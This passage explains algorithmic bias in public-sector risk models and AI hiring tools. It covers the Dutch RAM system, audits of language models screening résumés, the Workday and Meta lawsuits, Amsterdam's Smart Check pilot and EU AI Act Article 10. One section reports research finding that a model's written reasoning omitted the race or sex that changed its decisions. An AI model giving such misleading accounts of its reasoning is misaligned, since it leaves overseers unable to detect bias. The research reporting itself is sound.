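The authority has since found similar problems elsewhere in the tax office. Its letter *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, July 2025) concerns the Risk Analysis Model (RAM), which the tax office used from 1998 to May 2018. Inspectors could use RAM to select taxpayers by almost any criteria, and nobody supervised their choices. The authority concluded that the office had used RAM unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, including by nationality. It considered the violations serious enough for a heavy penalty but imposed none, partly because they had ended more than seven years earlier.

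Compensating the people affected will be difficult because investigators found records of only 1,170 of the estimated 500,000 selections that inspectors made with RAM. In 14 of these, inspectors had selected people for having Bulgarian, Romanian, Afghan or Albanian nationality, and in 61 they had used postcodes. The authority expects that only a small percentage of those harmed can receive compensation.

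The authority also examined six similar systems still in use at the tax office and customs. None of them lets employees make their own risk selections, which had been the worst feature of RAM. But it told the tax office to phase out two of them as soon as possible because of the risk to personal data. One gave 18,000 employees access to practically everything the tax office knew about a person.

In August 2025 the authority asked the tax office for a plan to test all its automated selection tools. It had serious concerns about whether the office could objectively justify the criteria these tools use, a justification that had also been missing for the nationality indicator. The office delivered the plan in December. In *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026), dated 23 February, the authority called the plan a solid basis for preventing discrimination but warned that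 the outcome depended on how the office carried it out. The tax office intends to finish testing the tools that pose the greatest risk to citizens and small businesses by 31 December 2026, and to repair any faults after that. If it falls behind, the authority may take stronger enforcement measures.

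## Hiring with language models

Like the Dutch benefits office, Amazon trained a model on its own records. In 2014 a team began building a tool that rated applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the tool neutral to those terms but could not rule out that it would pick up other signs of an applicant's sex. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017 and said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

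A shortage of women in the records does not by itself explain the penalty. As with the program at St George's, a model that predicts an applicant's chance of selection should learn from how often women succeeded, not from how many applied. But a model that scores applicants by how closely they resemble past recruits would penalise women if few had been hired. If 90 of 100 people hired were men, the word "women's" would appear on hardly any of their résumés. It is unclear whether Amazon's tool worked this way or learned from recruiters who had preferred men.

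### General text and later tuning

Many employers now use language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing. The model doesn't depend on one employer's hiring history, but its training text describes a world in which some groups have held most of the good jobs. GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates* attributes bias in résumé screening to models learning existing privileges from their training data.

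Developers then tune the model. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers also write rules, for example against prejudiced answers, and train the model to follow them. The training data and the designers' choices can therefore push the model in opposite directions.

Suppose training on general text leaves a model 3 percentage points more likely to recommend an interview for a white applicant than for an equally good Black one. The people who rate its answers see one case at a time, so they can't detect a gap of 3 points and can only mark down answers that look prejudiced. The developers therefore know which way to correct the model but not by how much. If the ratings shift it by 5 points, it ends up favouring Black applicants by 2.

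### Changing only the name

Researchers look for such gaps with a paired-résumé audit, adapted from the earlier experiments on human employers. They have the model evaluate the same résumé twice, once with a typically white name and once with a typically Black one.

Only pairs in which the model treats the two applicants differently contribute to the gap in callback rates. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of applicants, one with a white name and one with a Black name. The model would have called back only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443, a gap of (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Gao and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points within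 employers.

A name also suggests a person's class, income and background, so the audit measures the response to all of these together. The audit also cannot detect bias in how a model judges real differences between résumés, such as a career break.

### White names in 85% of tests

In the best-known early audit, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan put names on more than 550 real résumés and had three language models rank them for over 500 job listings in nine occupations. According to the University of Washington (2024), the models favored white names in 85% of tests and Black names in 9%, and male names in 52% and female names in 11%. They never favored Black male names over white male names. They favored Black female names over Black male names in 67% of tests and the reverse in 15%.

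The 85% is the share of tests with a statistically significant preference, not the size of the advantage. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) estimates the size for one of the models, comparing white and Black men. If a recruiter took the top 50 candidates, the lower of the two groups' selection rates would average 0.76 of the higher. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination, and the ratio was below 0.8 in 55% of the tests.

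However, this ratio is always the lower rate divided by the higher, so chance alone pulls it below 1. If a coin toss assigned each of the 50 places to one of two equally large groups, the ratio would average about 0.81 and fall below 0.8 in 48% of tests. The models' preference for white names was consistent, but in this comparison it was probably much smaller than "85%" suggests.

These were also embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers instead of answering questions. A résumé's rank depends on how close its numbers are to those of the job description. The tuning that teaches a chatbot to avoid prejudiced answers has little bearing on such a ranking.

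### A reversal in realistic settings

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested chatbot models and found the opposite preference. They first used simple prompts like those in earlier studies, plus an instruction not to discriminate, and the gaps between groups were close to zero.

They then kept the instruction against discrimination in the prompt and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white applicants. The gap for a smaller model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all the tests, the largest gaps were about 12 points, and whenever a gap appeared,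 it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

Meta says on its careers page that it wants people from all backgrounds, which could have contributed to the gap. But when Karvonen and Marks deleted every such phrase, the gap stayed about the same.

Asking three of the models to reason step by step before answering removed the gap in the Meta test, but it came back when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex, its written reasoning never mentioned either, so a manager checking that reasoning would have seen no sign of the bias.

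Removing names did not hide applicants' race, because the models could infer it from membership in the alumni network of a college such as Morehouse, where most students are Black.

### Editing race out of the model

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal calculations. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and took the difference as the direction that represents race. They did the same for sex. If *v* is the model's list of numbers at some point, *u* is one of these directions (with length 1) and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups, the edit is:

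*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

The product *v* · *u* measures how far the text lies along the direction. If it averages 4 for texts about men and 2 for texts about women, the edit sets it to 3 for every text and leaves the rest of *v* unchanged.

This cut the gaps in the four edited models to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when a college was the only clue to race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. But the method requires access to a model's internal numbers, which employers don't have when they rent a closed model such as GPT-4o.

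### Audits from 2026

Gao and colleagues put the same question to 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and asked each model to say in one word whether to call the applicant. The table shows the results for five of the models, in percentage points. A plus sign means an advantage for white or male names, and a minus sign means an advantage for Black or female names.

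| Model | White against Black names | Male against female names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black names and none significantly favoured white names. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The largest racial gap was 3.01 points, in a small Llama model from Meta. The largest gap by sex was 5.80 points in favour of women, in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

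Gao and colleagues suggest that tuning first overcorrected the bias in the general text and then improved. The order of OpenAI's models fits this explanation, since GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points. But the researchers did not test it, and developers change both the training text and the tuning between versions. The comparison also includes only one "before" model.

Other recent audits mostly find small effects. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,909 decisions from four models on hiring, lending and medical triage. In hiring, the effects that remained significant after statistical correction were at most a third as large as the ordinary variation between repeated answers, and white men's names scored lowest each time. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Vohra and Ravikiran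 compared applications that differed only by name in hiring, lending and triage, and that none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction.

Pay is an exception. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. They asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary. All five estimated higher salaries for the men's versions, by 1.0 to 2.8% on average. For GPT-4o-mini in the role of a recruiter, the difference was $899.

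The men's versions also used different words, such as "decisive" where the women's said "empathetic". Keita and colleagues used 300 résumés to separate the effect of wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. The men's wording raised the estimate in every case they tested. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only half the cases, where they explained roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. So a woman who describes herself in words people often use for women might lose money even if the employer hides her name.

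### Why the audits disagree

A model asked whether to interview a woman may make a judgment about fairness, while a model asked what salary to expect may give a forecast. An accurate forecast would be lower for women, because American women earn less on average. If an employer uses that forecast to set a woman's pay, it can pass the inequality on, as forecasts of mortgage defaults can.

In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the choice between rating applicants one at a time and ranking them against each other affected the results almost as much as the applicants' names did.

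Context can change the measured gap even if the model's preference stays the same. Suppose a typically Black name adds two points to a hidden score. The name changes the decision only for applicants who would otherwise be within two points below the cut-off. If the job is easy to get and only 8 of 1,000 applicants are that close, the gap is 0.8 percentage points, but if the employer is selective and 60 are that close, the gap is 6 percentage points. This may partly explain why Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps than Gao and colleagues, though it wouldn't account for every change they saw.

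Some reported gaps between groups are probably noise. A model can give the same résumé a slightly different score each time, so researchers often compare the spread between groups with the difference between two identical runs. Morla and colleagues show that this comparison is unfair when there are more than two groups. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, two runs differ by 2.3 points on average, while the highest and lowest of six groups differ by 5.1 points, or 2.25 times as much, even without bias. In an early draft of their paper, they had treated a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity.

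Taken together, the audits do not support the claim that current chatbots generally reject Black applicants or women because of their names. They do not support calling the models fair either, because changing the prompt can produce a gap of 10 points. To learn how its system behaves, an employer has to test that model with its own prompt and jobs, and repeat the test after each update.

### When a recruiter has the last word

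In one survey, 80% of organisations that used AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. This review protects applicants only if the reviewers notice biased recommendations, and the experiments with faces showed that people can adopt a model's bias.

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a test with 528 people recruited online. For each job, participants saw five male candidates and chose three to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often.

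The researchers then showed participants recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. Participants favoured whichever group the recommendations favoured, white or non-white. Even when the AI recommended candidates of only one race, people's choices matched its advice about 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% among people who first took an implicit association test, the kind of test whose scores did not predict which engineers wrote biased code.

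The participants were not professional recruiters and had nothing to lose from a bad choice. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. When a job comes in, software suggests 100 people from a database of CVs. The software is a model trained to match CVs with jobs, not a chatbot. Recruiters can use the list or search for candidates themselves.

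Across 58,765 jobs, the researchers compared the share of women in the database who were selected with the share of men who were. A ratio of 1 between these shares means women and men were selected at the same rate.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The software alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |

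Unlike the online participants, these recruiters could look beyond the software's recommendations, and they did not simply copy them. The ratio was 0.79 among the people they contacted from its list and 0.88 among those they then found by searching.

The cause of the difference is harder to establish. Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the jobs in the second and third rows may differ. Recruiters were probably not deliberately balancing men and women, because the search results hid names and photographs. The ratio counts everyone in the database, whether or not they suited the job, so a value below 1 does not prove discrimination.

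A recruiter may also read only a summary written by a model. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, analysed nearly a million summaries by four models. The facts hardly changed with the applicant's name, but the praise sometimes did, mostly in the strongest and weakest cases. In a simulated hiring process, these changes made decisions less stable without consistently hurting one group. If 50 people lose an interview because of their names and 50 others gain one, an audit that measures only the average effect will show no difference.

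### Models that prefer their own writing

Applicants use language models too, and an employer's model may favour text that the same model wrote. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were common. They had several models write a new opening summary based on the rest of each résumé, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one.

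Their measure is the share of comparisons in which the model chose its own text minus the share in which it chose the human text. A score of 80% means it chose its own nine times out of ten. Adjusted for writing quality, the larger models' scores were between 67% and 82%. Three of these models chose their own summaries even when human judges thought the human-written ones were better. Preferences between one model's writing and another's were weaker and less consistent.

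The researchers also simulated hiring in 24 occupations, with ten applicants competing for four interviews. Applicants who had the employer's model write their résumé summaries were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

This bias is not directly related to race or sex, and a paired-résumé audit would miss it. It could still do more harm to groups that have less access to the right tool. It also fits the older category of emergent bias, since it appears only once applicants start using the same software as employers.

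Telling a model to ignore who wrote the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own writing, reduced its preference for text it had written by 17 to 63%. In the direct comparisons, Xu and colleagues showed the models only the summaries, so the preference may be weaker when a model also sees a candidate's full work history.

### The price of a wrong rejection

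Employers buy screening software mainly to get through applications quickly. Suppose 2,000 people apply for ten jobs. A recruiter who spends three minutes on each application needs 100 hours, which costs $4,000 at $40 an hour. A model that costs one cent per application can screen them all for $20. If it wrongly rejects 50 good applicants, they lose their chance at a job, but the employer loses almost nothing as long as plenty of good applicants remain.

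Because of selective labels, the employer will not discover the mistake either, so it has one less reason to pay for better software. If many employers use the same model, the same people may also be turned down by all of them, whereas different recruiters would have made different mistakes.

Companies that sell the software have little to gain from looking for bias. A good result may help sales slightly, but a bad one could become evidence in a lawsuit. Cost is a poor excuse not to test, since Morla and colleagues say their whole test costs less than $10 per model. Outside pressure therefore matters. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk.

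### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley filed a major American lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. He alleges that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

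In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the lawsuit against Workday proceed on the theory that the company, though not the employer, could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group.

Her latest reported ruling came on June 22, 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

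These rulings decide which claims may go ahead, and none of them finds that the software discriminated. Workday calls the allegations false and says that its tools look only at qualifications, that it tests them rigorously, and that they do not make hiring decisions. The claim about employment gaps shows that the answer about qualifications is incomplete, because an employer may regard a gap as a matter of qualifications even when an illness caused it.

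### The suit over Meta's layoffs

Employers can use similar tools to decide whom to dismiss. Twenty-six people sued Meta in 2026, claiming that it had used discriminatory AI tools to choose them for layoffs because they had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. In July, Judge William Orrick refused to stop Meta from completing the dismissals. He noted that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta lawsuit highlights issues on discriminatory AI tools* (2026).

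That ruling shows how hard it is to obtain proof quickly, but it does not settle whether Meta used AI in the way the plaintiffs allege. Like most American workers, the plaintiffs had also signed agreements to take disputes to private arbitration, so they cannot sue as a group and any evidence that emerges stays confidential. BNN Bloomberg cites these obstacles to explain why a widely predicted wave of lawsuits over AI at work has not arrived.

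### Federal policy after April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had supported Mobley's case in a 2024 brief, told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 rule on lending also moves away from disparate impact liability.

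Rejected applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, as Mobley has, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But they have lost the help of an agency that could demand an employer's records, and a single rejection rarely reveals a model's bias. State law also matters more now. If Lin's reading of California law survives, it could cover many applicants in other states, because so much of the software comes from companies based in California.

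## Amsterdam's Smart Check: an attempt to keep bias out

In 2019, as the national benefits scandal was coming to light, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city tried to prevent bias from the start and was unusually open about the project. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes how the city released code and documents as soon as Lighthouse asked for them. Lighthouse analysed them with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

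When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to the city's investigators. The investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the applicant may wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial review.

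### Fewer investigations as the goal

Amsterdam's stated aim was a safeguard against bias from incentives. The national benefits office was under pressure to recover money, whereas Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find real problems in a larger share of those it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the purpose was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

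Money was still a factor. The city projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. But because the city had promised fewer investigations, an increase in investigations would count as a failure even if it brought in money.

### Features, reviewers and welfare recipients

Several safeguards dealt with the designers' choices. One was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose having several addresses on file adds 0.4 to an applicant's total, bringing it to 0.3. The score is then 0.57, just above the 0.56 at which Smart Check flagged an application. Without the addresses it would be 0.48. Staff can see why the model flagged this person, but not whether having several addresses is really associated with errors or is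 just more common among recent migrants.

Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the public algorithm register, also describes checks by people. One enforcement employee would decide whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate it, and someone in a different department would make the final decision. Staff received training and instructions not to trust the model too much.

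The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The city first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and the council's comments led the designers to use fewer features and drop age. After six months the council stopped taking part. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

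Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, credits the council of recipients with "valuable input". That is fair for the model's features, but the council's main advice was to stop, and the city went ahead. Elected city councillors had even less say, since they heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start.

### The first model's wrongful flags

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether staff had found the case "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this term was open to interpretation. More than half of the cases were labeled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

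To test for bias from the data, the city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

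Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row shows the opposite pattern from the others, a conflict also found in the loan model. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure understates the gap among applicants who had done nothing wrong, where non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones.

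The table also implies that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch people in this comparison needed investigation. They can't have been a typical set of applicants if caseworkers normally flagged 7%.

### What reweighting changes

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to everyone else.

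A simple way to choose the weights is to divide the number of cases expected if nationality made no difference by the actual number.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

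The weights affect the model even though nationality is not one of its features. Suppose 70 of the non-Western people and 30 of the Western people have several addresses, and that within each group, having several addresses is unrelated to errors. In the raw records, 54% of the people with several addresses were worth investigating, compared with 46% of the others, so the model would treat having several addresses as a warning sign. With the weights, the figure is 50% for both, so having several addresses no longer affects the model's predictions.

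The weights can't correct a wrong label. Perhaps 20 of the 60 non-Western cases were harmless mistakes that an investigator would have excused in a Western applicant. All 60 now count for less, but those 20 are still labeled as worth investigating, so the model still learns that such mistakes are suspicious.

Weights also cannot fill a gap in the records. If caseworkers never sent self-employed Western applicants for investigation, there are no such cases to give more weight to, yet the model still has to score those people when they apply. This is the selective labels problem again, since Amsterdam's records came only from people someone had already chosen to investigate.

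On the city's test data, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often, and most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference between groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents, and it did not try to correct the bias against men, which remained.

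Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal averages could also hide unfairness to combinations of groups. For example, a model might wrongly flag 20 of 100 Dutch men, 10 of 100 Dutch women, 10 of 100 non-Dutch men and 20 of 100 non-Dutch women. Men and women would each have 30 wrongful flags, as would Dutch and non-Dutch people, but the model would wrongly flag non-Dutch women twice as often as Dutch women.

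### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The city's register gives the dates as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives them as June to August.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved to be flagged. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

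The extra investigations have a likely explanation. A score of 0.56 means roughly even odds only in data where about half the cases deserve investigation. If the true share among applicants is 7%, and the cases otherwise look alike, the same evidence means:

odds = 0.07/0.93 × 0.56/0.44 = 0.096

That is a chance of about 9%, so the city would have investigated many people on very weak grounds. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and says raising it would have been easy.

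The change of direction is harder to explain. Reweighting alone can't account for it, because on the earlier data the same reweighted model had treated Dutch and non-Dutch people about equally but was still biased against men. The new applications, or how staff judged them, must have differed in some way, unless the change was partly chance. If the pilot had 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men and 146 of the women, the rate for women would be 22% higher. With no bias, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time. The real number of wrong flags may have been higher, which would make chance a weaker explanation.

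In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. Paul de Koning, who had managed it, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

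### Three readings of the failure

The pilot can be seen as a test that worked, because the city defined success in advance, measured it, and stopped within months, whereas the national benefits office kept its model running for years. But the pilot still did harm, since some of the people it wrongly flagged were investigated. The earlier tests had also made the city overconfident. Before the pilot, the city stated in the model's register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

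De Koning and others on the team thought the method could still work and wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The threshold was fixable. The training data was a more serious problem because the records were selective. The obvious remedy is to investigate a random sample of applicants. But if 7% of them warrant investigation, a sample as large as the original training set would put over 3,100 people through a needless investigation, which the city had started the project to avoid. A smaller sample would do less harm but would contain few applications with real problems for the model to learn from.

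The Participation Council held that the city should not score applicants at all. One argument for this view, from Amnesty International (2023), is that building such systems without bias is almost impossible in practice. De Zwart's objection would apply even to an unbiased model, since he doubts that a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He suggested that the city instead look for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

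The council's point about the 3% is a better argument against investigating so many people by any method than against the algorithm in particular. Caseworkers were already sending people for investigation, and a model that really reduced the number would have made the system less intrusive. Members of the council wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the burden of documenting every change in their circumstances, and officials' distrust of them. Judging by the pilot, they were right to oppose using the algorithm on live applications. The case for another attempt depends on finding a decent way to get the data.

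### The caseworkers' own bias

The city had also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The live pilot showed the same pattern. These results depend on what investigators later decided, so any prejudice in those decisions would distort the results.

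When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to its existing process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called that "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not surprised to hear that the existing process discriminated, and replied that the council had always said so.

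The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but postponed it several times. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, lists existing precautions. A second person checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city doesn't ask about or record religion or origin. But the second person may share the first one's assumptions, and without data on origin the city can't test for bias by origin the way it could for nationality.

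### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some of Amsterdam's precautions compulsory. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The European Commission's examples of such systems include one that flags benefit applications for a person to investigate. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes the guidelines on this classification as a draft open for consultation.

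The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to examine the data used to train and test these systems for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Developers must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases, paying particular attention where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. They must also state what they assume the data measures and identify gaps in it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

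Amsterdam voluntarily did much of what Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires. It would probably have fallen shortest on representativeness, because it trained the model on data about people already under suspicion and then used it to score everyone who applied for welfare. Article 10 doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use, and a developer could meet all its requirements without asking welfare recipients whether they want to be scored.

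The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. It moved the permission to test for bias with sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it beyond the developers of high-risk systems. Organisations may use such data only if other data is inadequate, must delete it afterwards and may not give other parties access to it. Outside auditors may therefore have to work as the journalists did in Amsterdam, where the city ran the tests itself and sent back only totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

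The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. Article 10 will apply to systems like Smart Check from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that started using such a model today, and didn't significantly change its design, would have more than three and a half years to comply.
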